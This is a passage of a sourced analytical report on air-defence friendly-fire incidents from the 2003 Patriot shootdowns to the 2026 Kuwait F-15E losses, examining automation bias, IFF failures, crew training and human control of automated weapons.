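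The position of *Vincennes* also weakens the Navy's case. In two warnings, the crew said the ship was in international waters, but the US Department of Defense investigation found that it entered Iran's territorial waters during the engagement with the boats. The report does not give the time of entry, so the warnings may have been accurate when the crew sent them. The rules allowed a ship to enter those waters only while pursuing an attacker that remained an imminent threat.

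The evidence on whether the boats were such a threat is mostly American testimony. Rogers said he had been ready to break off until they turned towards him, and *Montgomery*'s captain reported that two of them seemed to approach. Fogarty worked for Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the operation, and had no access to the airliner's flight recorder or wreckage.

Rogers's decision was defensible given what his officers had told him. He believed a fighter was diving towards his ship, and he waited longer than he had to. How he had arranged his team is easier to criticise, because he relied on a single adviser for the air picture while he concentrated on the boats. Crist issued an administrative censure to one officer, whose name the released copy omits. Crowe recommended withdrawing the censure, and the Secretary of Defense did so.

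Two sailors on *Sides*, about 18 miles away, identified the same aircraft as a commercial flight and remembered telling the officer in charge of the watch, who did not recall it. The ship's captain decided that the aircraft was no threat, partly because it was not heading for his ship and was sending out no military radar signals, and partly because F-14s had little ability to attack ships. He had an easier decision than Rogers, who was fighting boats and had the aircraft flying straight at him. But the crew's judgements show that people with similar equipment could doubt the F-14 label or the danger. The investigation's timeline records no message from *Sides* passing these doubts to *Vincennes*.

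Crist approved most of Fogarty's findings. He also promised to correct the order under which *Vincennes* had labelled the airliner an assumed enemy as soon as it left the coast.

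## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down allied aircraft in 2003?

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong and shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The crew of USS *Vincennes* had made the opposite mistake in 1988, when they trusted one another's reports over a computer that had the correct altitude.

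Patriot's job in that war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Crews could also fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the crews mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile.

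### From radar echo to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, a control station and eight launchers, according to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992). About six batteries form a battalion, whose headquarters coordinates them. Patriot's computer classifies what the radar detects by comparing an object's height, speed and path, and any IFF reply, with stored criteria. It then displays a symbol for an aircraft or a type of missile on the operators' screens. The crew add what they know from headquarters or other radars and apply the rules of engagement for that class of object to decide whether to fire. The interceptor flies towards a predicted meeting point and finds the target with its own sensor as it gets close. The crew can abort it in flight.

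Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ only in whether the launch waits for an operator's approval. In both, the computer first classifies the object, and that classification determines which rules apply. If the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, an operator in semi-automatic mode can follow every rule for shooting at missiles and still hit the aircraft.

### An automatic mode designed for nuclear war

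An engineer at one of Patriot's main contractors told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, the first American anti-ballistic missile system to enter service, which operated only briefly in the 1970s. Once someone had approved the start of an engagement, Safeguard's computer ran most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for a weapon meant to fight "the first salvo of the Battle of Armageddon at the edge of space". Few friendly objects would have been up there, and a wasted interceptor would hardly have mattered in a nuclear war.

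Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft and enemy missiles fly in the same airspace. Hawley took part in studies of the system from the late 1970s until it entered service in January 1984. The studies suggested that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its fixed rules could not handle unusual or ambiguous objects. Automatic mode also gave operators few ways to influence an engagement once it had begun.

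The Army kept the mode because it was available and might be useful in a war with the Soviet Union, but initially instructed crews not to use it. Hawley recalled in a letter, published in Armed Forces Journal as *Controlling armed robots* (2011), that this was still the official position in about 1985.

That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles at Saudi Arabia and Israel. Intercepting a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for an operator to approve each one, so crews switched to automatic mode. The results seemed excellent, and President George H. W. Bush told workers at Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, that the system had shot down 41 of 42 Scuds.

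The true figure was probably far lower. According to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005), a congressional panel concluded in 1992 that Patriots had destroyed no more than four of 47. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found that the Army's documents did not support even the project manager's claim of 70%. Good data were scarce because Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones for fear that they would cause a shutdown. The Army therefore came to trust automatic mode without good evidence of how well it had worked.

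### The clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base did not fire at the missile.

To follow a Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be at the radar's next scan. It processed only the echoes from a small area around that point, called the range gate. If the prediction was too far off, the missile was outside the gate and the system lost it.

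The prediction depended on a clock that counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on. To convert the count into seconds, the computer needed the value of one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has no exact form in decimals. The computer could store only 24 binary digits, so each count introduced a tiny error. GAO's figures imply an error of about 0.000000095 seconds per count. In 100 hours the clock counted 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths, and the total error was

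3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

A Scud travels a long way in a third of a second. GAO calculated how far the gate would move from the centre of the target.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

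These distances assume a missile speed of about 2,000 m/s. Elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 m/s. At that speed the last distance would be about 575 m, which is still enough for the battery to have lost the missile.

Israeli forces did attach recorders to their Patriots, and on 11 February the Army received their data, which showed that the gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. Patriot officials told GAO that the system would lose a Scud at a shift of 50%. Because the shift grows steadily with time, it would reach 50% after 8 × 50 ÷ 20 = 20 hours. But Army officials did not calculate this limit from the data before the attack. The original designers had expected a battery to stay in one place for only a few hours, and officials assumed that American crews were not running theirs for eight hours at a time.

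On 21 February, the Army warned crews that "very long run times" could cause the problem, without saying how long that was. Switching the system off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and would have reset the clock. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, and the corrected software got there the next day.

Requiring a person's approval would not have helped, because the computer had lost the missile and there was no shot to approve. But the accident was a clear warning that Patriot could fail without its crew noticing. Hawley says the Army instead came home from the war complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of supervising automated systems and urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious about automatic mode, but he "got nowhere". The Army then reduced its crews' experience and training.

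### A Tornado in the wrong category

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. The crew launched an interceptor, which hit the Tornado at about 17,900 feet and killed the pilot and navigator.

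The best public account is the Royal Air Force inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004). The inquiry had statements from British and American witnesses and data from the aircraft's recorder. Several of the eight contributory factors it listed concerned how Patriot classified objects. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met them when the aircraft began its descent. The inquiry board thought the Army should have set much narrower criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

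A working IFF reply would have prevented the mistake. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the flight. The most likely cause was a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The airmen could not follow the procedures for returning without IFF because they did not know it had failed.

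All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, but the Patriot battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board believed this made the accident more likely. Loading the codes might not have saved this aircraft, though, because a power failure could have stopped it from sending either encrypted or unencrypted replies.

The battery's communications equipment was also still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board described the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that the crew had no direct link to headquarters. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

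The crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real, and the Army had trained crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators for US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence, and that the command's officials blamed the aircraft's failed IFF. The British board agreed that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, but it also concluded that the rules were not robust enough to protect friendly aircraft.

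Neither inquiry's public findings specify which mode the battery was in. Hawley's letter treats both shootdowns as failures of automatic mode, and the Defense Science Board calls the batteries' operating procedure "largely automatic". But the British summary, which is more detailed on this incident, says the crew launched the missile. They therefore probably took some action to fire, although the summary may have used "launched" loosely. The crew spent their minute deciding whether to stop a launch if the battery was in automatic mode, or whether to approve one if it was in semi-automatic mode. Either way, they had the same false classification and lacked other information.

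### The F-16 that fired first

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of the Iraqi city of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile at the radar. According to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, Central Command reported no American casualties and said the missile had damaged the radar. The Defense Science Board said the F-16 fired because the battery was believed to be an enemy missile system.

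It is uncertain how close the battery came to firing. A radar can track a friendly aircraft without its crew planning to shoot, but *Patriots Aim at Friendly Forces Again* (2003) cites a Washington Post report that this battery had "prepared to fire". StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery in automatic mode. If so, nobody was at the controls to stop a launch, and the battery was then autonomous in Hawley's strict sense. The Defense Science Board's summary doesn't mention this, and StrategyPage is not reliable enough to settle the question.

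The F-16 pilot made much the same mistake as the crew that had shot down the Tornado. He mistook an ally's radar for an enemy's and fired at it. The crew had thought the Tornado was the kind of missile he fired.

Other pilots had similar encounters and relied on quick reactions to protect themselves from friendly batteries. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the defence analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who reported that several allied crews had to manoeuvre sharply and drop chaff after Patriot radars locked on to them. The crews also called radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock.

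### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units looked for a way to check a target before the system fired. Hawley says they began keeping their launchers on standby. The batteries could then stay in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. As a result, an order to prepare for an attack was also an order to fire.

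On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, who was managing the air battle at battalion headquarters, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," and the first available launcher fired. According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode.

Patriot's newest interceptor, the PAC-3, destroys a target by hitting it directly and switches on its own seeker for the final approach. The seeker had no ballistic missile to find, but an F/A-18 was nearby. MIT Technology Review reports that two PAC-3s killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as he flew back to his aircraft carrier. According to UPI (2003), he had written in his last e-mail home that avoiding Patriots was one of his main concerns.

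Theodore Postol, an MIT physicist who had exposed Patriot's poor results in 1991, suggested that the batteries had interfered with one another. When radars operate close together, one can pick up another's pulses and calculate a false position from them. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes a similar effect when neighbouring Patriot radars track the same aircraft. Postol also thought the interceptors were at fault, because they should have searched only a limited area and not turned towards a jet on a very different path.

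According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two Patriot batteries mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. If the batteries were interfering with each other, their errors were not independent, and the second battery's report added little evidence that the target was a missile.

Accounts disagree about whether an operator approved the launch. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses wrote in a 2019 report, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, that an operator approved Patriot's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny" of the information he had. Hawley describes an automatic launch that nobody intended. Both men are well placed to know, since Hawley led the Army's study of crew performance in these accidents and Lewis briefed the Defense Science Board on Patriot's record in the war. The two accounts may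 describe the same act, if Lewis counts the order to ready the launchers as approval.

Hawley's version is more convincing because it explains how the launchers fired after units had taken a precaution against automatic launches. It also fits an Army board's recommendation to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors in flight. If he had deliberately ordered the shot, the board would probably have blamed him for that instead. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair because the evidence looked much clearer afterwards than it had at the time.

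The published findings do not resolve the matter. They include the conclusion that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but no details. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command took more than 20 months to release the findings. White's father, who had flown combat missions in Vietnam, told reporters that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

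### Two errors in 11 shots or three in 12

Hawley and Ding agree about the events but count them differently. In Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley counts two fratricides among 11 engagements, since American batteries fired at nine ballistic missiles and two friendly aircraft. Ding counts three among 12, covering friendly fire that involved Patriot on either side, and so includes the F-16 incident, in which Patriot was the target and fired nothing. Hawley's figure, 18%, is therefore the better measure of how often Patriot shot at the wrong thing.

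Neither count includes the amount of friendly air traffic, which the Defense Science Board reported. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and Patriot shot down roughly one in 20,000. The risk was higher for flights that passed near a battery, since many never did. Although these errors were rare, they made up nearly a fifth of Patriot's shots because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. More than 60 American and allied batteries were in the region, and the board estimated that they had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If they had two million, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to explain both losses.

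Hawley's count also supports the British criticism of the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. All nine correct shots were at ballistic missiles. American batteries shot down only one object that they had classified as an anti-radiation missile, the Tornado.

The board judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles. It was confident that eight of the nine interceptions had worked and thought the ninth probably had. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths, although they were slower than some and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. Automatic operation and trust in the software would have suited the heavy missile attacks that planners expected, but no such attacks took place.

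The board was most critical of encrypted IFF, which had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same weakness for years, and the board was puzzled that nobody had pushed hard enough to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Air Force's radar aircraft and the Navy's Aegis ships could not reliably share and match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board recommended fixing IFF, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

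### Why the crews did not question the computer

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence school, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert when their work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The researchers spent several months reading documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. Hawley was reluctant to blame the crews, who had done what the Army had taught them.

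He thought Vane was asking for something people cannot do reliably. Watching a screen on which almost nothing unusual happens takes hard mental effort, and attention fades. When something goes wrong, an operator who has only been watching depends at first on the machine's interpretation, which may itself be wrong.

Training made this worse because crews practised fixed drills and qualified by carrying them out correctly, so they had little experience of ambiguous cases or of the computer being wrong. The British inquiry found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had trained to recognise general types of threat but not false alarms. The Army's own investigators criticised its "fascination with and blind faith in technology" and thought Patriot was too lethal for crews with so little training.

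The Army also moved soldiers to other jobs before they could become experts. According to Hawley's article in Armed Forces Journal, an operator needs several years of full-time work just to become competent.

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A little algebra shows what he means. Let *q* be the chance that the computer classifies a friendly aircraft as a missile, and *c* the chance that the crew notice the mistake in time. If a launch needs their approval, the chance of a wrong shot is

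*q* × (1 − *c*).

A crew that catches nine errors in ten reduces the danger by 90%. If the crew approves whatever the screen shows, *c* is zero and the chance is *q*, the same as with nobody there. Its approval then only adds a delay. For this reason, Hawley has little faith in the official requirement for "positive human control", which in his experience could mean no more than "a warm body" at the controls.

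The claim is persuasive, but training is only one of the things that determine *c*. The crew that shot down the Tornado had a minute to decide, a symbol that wrongly identified it as a missile, no IFF reply and a poor radio link. An expert might have asked why a missile would be descending towards an allied air base, but could not have seen tracks that never reached the battery. Ding doubts that more experienced operators would have made much difference, and puts more weight on how the Army and Raytheon developed the software. Training could more plausibly have prevented the F/A-18 shootdown, because someone who understood the automatic mode would have known that readying the launchers would let the system fire.

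Hawley also had a professional interest in the diagnosis, since he had been warning about automatic mode for years, but he had put the warning in a 1992 paper, 11 years before the accidents. An Army investigator later told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. According to Scharre, whom Ding quotes, the Army neither corrected the fault nor covered it in operators' training.

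### The changes and their price

First, the Air Force banned Patriot crews from firing without its permission, which removed the right of self-defence that had allowed the crew to shoot at the Tornado. But a Scud travels about 100 km in one minute at the speed GAO gives, so even a short call for permission could use up much of the time available to intercept it. In 2017, the Air Force still controlled every Patriot shot.

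The Army now uses a setting called Weapon Safe instead of leaving launchers on standby. The setting requires an operator's explicit consent before the system engages a track, so a commander can prepare the launchers without allowing them to fire automatically. The Army also added more checks by higher command and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. The British decided to check every aircraft's IFF after take-off and to add a cockpit warning to the Tornado for IFF failures.

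Under a later Army manual, which Brookings cites, crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. That rule alone would not have saved either aircraft shot down in 2003, because the crews believed they were firing at an anti-radiation missile and a ballistic missile, both of which, according to the manual, crews typically engage in automatic mode. Protecting a misclassified aircraft still depends on better classification or on someone noticing the error.

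Training changed less than equipment. Hawley's team demonstrated a course in which crews repeatedly practised difficult cases with expert instructors. Units could later get the additional simulators, but there was little follow-up on the new teaching method, which the team considered more important. After a later Patriot test, the Pentagon's head of operational testing reported that the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

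By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, but Hawley found that the Army had not substantially lengthened training and still moved operators on before they became proficient. When tests of new software departed from the script, crews made the same kinds of errors that had led to the 2003 shootdowns.

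## Have the same errors recurred since 2020?

Since 2020, air defence crews have repeated all the main errors of 1987, 1988 and 2003. They have shot down an airliner and several friendly aircraft, and drones have killed American soldiers whose defences never fired. The evidence varies greatly in quality. The US Navy has released a long investigation of one case, while the largest loss of friendly aircraft, over Kuwait in 2026, is known mostly from anonymous officials.

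### Flight 752 and a radar with the wrong bearings

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian crew fired two missiles at Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had attacked American troops in Iraq a few hours earlier. Iran's air defences were on high alert in case the United States struck back, according to the German broadcaster DW. Iran took several days to admit that its forces had shot down the airliner.

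The missiles came from a Tor-M1, a tracked vehicle that carries its own radar. The crew has to realign the system after each move. In its final report, which World of Aviation quotes, Iran said the crew had failed to do so because of "human error". Binnie (2020) reported that Iranian investigators first put the misalignment at 107°. The final figure was 105°.

Such an error turns the whole picture on the operator's screen but leaves each aircraft's distance, height and speed unchanged. Flight 752 approached the launcher from the south-east, so it was flying roughly north-west, on a course of 315°. On the misaligned screen, its course became

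315° + 105° − 360° = 60°,

which is roughly north-east. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore looked like a low aircraft coming from the south-west, the direction of Iraq.

The operator was required to wait for permission to fire. By Iran's account, communication with the command centre was defective and he received no reply. He decided that the target was hostile and fired anyway. The launcher evidently let him fire without permission. Soviet nuclear forces had a stronger safeguard, because their peacetime settings physically blocked a launch.

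The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Release of Iran’s final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752* (2021) calls this account plausible but notes that Iran had provided no evidence for it. The Canadian government's Forensic Team examined the case separately and concluded in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752* that the operator fired deliberately but had probably mistaken the airliner for a hostile target. He had also probably failed to notice the misalignment during the six hours after the unit deployed.

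The Forensic Team was more critical of the operator's superiors than Iran was. It said that an error of 105° "should have been obvious" to the command unit, because the directions it gave would not have matched those on the operator's screen. The team also thought that the crew had very likely discussed earlier departures from the same airport with the command unit. If so, each of those flights was a chance to discover the mistake. These are inferences, since only Iran has full access to the evidence and witnesses, but they make it harder to blame one operator for everything.

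The radar detected and tracked the airliner, but it was people who misaligned the radar, identified the target and fired. People had also decided to let airliners take off during the alert. Global Affairs Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* devotes an annex to the explanations for why Iran left its airspace open. Closing it would have protected the passengers even with the radar misaligned and the link to command broken. The United States did not attack Tehran that night, so any aircraft the crew fired at would have been the wrong one.

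Iran's final report partly blamed the airline, which it said should have followed events on social media. As the Forensic Team pointed out, the same report acknowledged that no other airline leaving the airport that day had restricted its flights because of the risk.

### Two drones in early 2024

On 28 January 2024, a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites two American officials who said the drone flew in low while an American drone was returning to the base. The defenders may have confused the two, and nobody tried to shoot down the attacking drone.

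This preliminary account came from unnamed officials. It does not make clear whether the sensors showed two drones and somebody assumed that both were friendly, or whether they showed only one. People misidentified a target if the sensors showed both drones, but had no second target to identify if the sensors showed only one.

A month later, the German frigate *Hessen* made the opposite mistake and fired two missiles at an American MQ-9 drone. Both missed. The frigate had just arrived in the Red Sea to protect merchant ships from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Sprenger (2024) reports in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate* that the drone was flying without a transponder that would have identified it as friendly. The Germans had asked nearby allies about the drone before firing.

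*Hessen*'s crew asked allies about the drone, which should have identified it, but either the allies did not know about the drone or their answer did not reach the ship in time. The drone survived because the missiles missed, through luck or a technical fault. *Hessen* was in a European Union operation, while other warships were in an American-led one. US Central Command was investigating the incident with the EU to improve how they shared the airspace.

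A wrong shot does less harm when nobody is on board the target. Under the rule in the first section, a crew should therefore be willing to fire on weaker evidence, which makes the decision by *Hessen*'s crew easier to defend. The same reasoning would have favoured firing at Tower 22, where a mistake would have destroyed one American drone. But a base whose own drones return regularly cannot fire at every drone it is unable to identify, and soldiers who have watched many safe returns will expect another.

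### USS Gettysburg fires at its own carrier's jets

On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* was defending the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea when it shot down one of the carrier's F/A-18 jets and nearly hit another. The Navy released a 152-page investigation a year later. The most detailed accounts of the investigation are Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos how the Navy shot down its own jet* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

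The carrier's aircraft had taken off at about 5 p.m. on 21 December for the group's first strikes on the Houthis. Link 16, a data link that ships and aircraft use to share tracks and friendly aircraft use to report their positions, was down from about 6 p.m. until just after 9 p.m. The Houthis answered the strikes sooner than the Americans expected, so commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. *Gettysburg*'s captain, Justin Hodges, was surprised and called his superiors to voice concern.

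The crew then had even less information. The cruiser limited its main radar's coverage while its helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead also had radar problems. A new watch took over in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the ship's IFF system was faulty. They believed that all the carrier's aircraft had landed, but jets were still coming in. The two that the ship later fired at were labelled "unknown" instead of "friendly".

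At 11:25 p.m. GMT (already 22 December in the Red Sea), the crew of *Gettysburg* mistook an F/A-18 for a Houthi anti-ship missile and fired. The pilot saw the interceptor rise from the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone until it turned towards him. He and his weapons officer ejected before it hit. About a minute later, the ship fired at a second jet. Its pilot accelerated and kept his hand on the ejection handle, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire.

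Someone radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's legal adviser noticed friendly tracks where the display had earlier shown a missile. But the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. *Gettysburg* had fired twice in about a minute, so at that rate it could have fired several more times before the order came. The investigators treated the launches as the captain's decision, not as an automatic action by Aegis.

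### How much the faulty equipment explains

*Gettysburg*'s IFF had been failing intermittently for weeks. At times it displayed old replies, did not show Mode 5 (the encrypted military code), or failed to match replies to the tracks that the ships shared. A missile never answers an IFF query, so a missing reply is evidence of a missile only to the extent that the system reliably displays replies from friendly aircraft.

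Invented numbers show the effect. Suppose a crew thinks that an approaching object is as likely to be a missile as a friendly jet. If the system displays 98% of friendly replies, a missing reply raises the chance of a missile to

1 ÷ (1 + 0.02) ≈ 0.98,

or 98%. If faults mean that it displays only 60% of them, the chance is

1 ÷ (1 + 0.4) ≈ 0.71,

or 71%. A crew unaware of the faults would be 98% sure in both cases.

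Even a 71% chance of a missile might justify firing at something that could sink the ship. The belief that every friendly jet had landed was probably more damaging. If the crew had known that jets were still approaching the carrier, they might have put the chance of a missile at 1 in 10 before the query. Getting no reply through the faulty system would then have raised that chance only to about 22%, and the sensible next step would have been to call the carrier.

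Poor preparation made that belief harder to correct. *Gettysburg* was responsible for the group's air defence, but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning the strikes. One officer said he would have liked more than two days of joint practice at sea. The air defence plan for that night had not reached every unit. The Houthis' early response added to the crews' stress, according to The War Zone.

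The Navy's short public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions only human causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not press the captain hard enough to reconsider. It omits the failures of the IFF and Link 16. Yet a senior officer told reporters that the IFF fault was "not just a cruiser issue" and affected the fleet generally. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software.

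The full investigation found the captain's decision "neither responsible nor prudent", given all the information available to him, and the Navy removed him from command in January 2025. But investigators also found that people at several levels could have prevented the mistake. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the strike group.

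The IFF failure and the crew's judgment are both necessary to explain the error. Working IFF would have identified the jets, but the crew concluded that an unidentified object was a missile while others in the strike group had better information. *Gettysburg*'s crew trusted equipment that was wrong, and in this respect the case resembles the Patriot batteries of 2003 more than USS *Vincennes*.

### A missed drone and three lost fighters in Kuwait

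Defences in Kuwait failed in opposite ways on consecutive days, soon after the United States went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba. Inquisitr's *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, reports that radar and other measures did not detect the drone and that no alarm sounded. Unlike at Tower 22, where somebody may have had a target to identify, nobody at Port Shuaiba had one, so neither quicker reactions nor an automatic mode could have helped.

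The Army's investigators concluded that commanders had made "every effort" to prevent casualties and recommended no discipline. A survivor has asked Congress for an independent investigation. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism* (2026) describes the Army's nearly 400-page report, which is so heavily redacted that outsiders can check little of the Army's case.

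At about 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), US Central Command blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time. Kuwait acknowledged the mistake.

Many people first suspected a Patriot battery, which was reasonable because Kuwait operates Patriots and American Patriots had shot down two allied aircraft in the same region in 2003. New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), published three days after the incident, described this suspicion as the general consensus but offered no evidence that a Patriot had fired.

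Most of the published evidence suggests instead that a fighter pilot shot down the three F-15Es. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 3 March, based on three people familiar with the first accounts, that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* adds that its pilot may have fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones. One F-15E had lost both tails and seemed to have burned at the rear, which Air Data News' *F-15 fighter jet crashed over Kuwait under unclear circumstances* described as consistent with a missile from behind. Air and Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cites people familiar with the matter who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18.

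This explanation is more convincing than the Patriot theory because it matches both the visible damage and the accounts of sources in two publications. It is still unofficial, since neither government appears to have published the result of an investigation by early December 2026, and Central Command's phrase "air defenses" could mean either a fighter or a ground battery. If a pilot did fire, he had to launch each missile himself. It is not publicly known what he thought the F-15Es were or whether their IFF was working. There is no public evidence that the deaths at Port Shuaiba made Kuwaiti crews quicker to fire, as the attack on USS *Stark* may have done for American captains.

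Another fighter pilot may have made a similar mistake later that year. An American F-16 went down off Oman on 4 December 2026, and its pilot ejected. People familiar with the initial review believed that another American fighter had shot it down, according to *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* (Gordon, 2026). Central Command said only that it was investigating the cause.

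### Errors compared with successful interceptions

Errors are easiest to count in the case of the German frigate *Hessen*. Germany's defence minister confirmed that it had shot down two hostile drones and failed twice to hit another aircraft. The aircraft it missed was friendly, which makes one error among the first three aircraft it fired at, but three is far too few to establish an error rate.

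A chart in the investigation of *Gettysburg* shows more than 200 Houthi attempts to attack US Navy forces in the Red Sea since October 2023. The number of interceptions may differ, because some attempts may have needed no response and others may have involved several missiles or drones. If American forces had fired at one hostile object in each of 200 attempts, the two jets *Gettysburg* fired at would make up about 1% of all their targets, compared with 18% for Patriot in 2003.

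That comparison makes the Navy look better than it should, because the Navy had many more real targets. As with Patriot, a fairer measure would include the number of friendly flights that passed within range, but the Navy has not published that number with its findings.

There is no similar figure for Kuwait, because Central Command's statement does not give the number of Iranian missiles and drones the Kuwaitis had shot down. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) allows a different comparison. By 5 October, it listed five crewed American combat jets shot down in the war with Iran, three by an ally and two by the enemy. One mistaken engagement accounts for all three losses to the ally. A single error can therefore make up a large share of a small total, and the count does not mean that Kuwait's defences were more dangerous to American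 pilots than Iran's.

The number of deaths also depended on what the crews hit or missed. The mistaken shots by *Hessen*, *Gettysburg* and the Kuwaitis killed nobody, because the targets were an uncrewed drone and jets with ejection seats. The two drones that no one shot down killed nine soldiers. Firing quickly is more dangerous where airliners fly, and the other cases alone don't show that crews should fire more readily, because the 176 people on Flight 752 had no way to escape.

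### Did AI identify any of the targets?

No published evidence shows that AI-based identification played a part in any of these cases. The New Lines Magazine article connected the Kuwait losses with a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over fully automated weapons, but it did not claim to know that AI had identified the F-15Es, and it acknowledged that human error might have been the cause. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, the case is a poor example of a machine choosing targets without human input.

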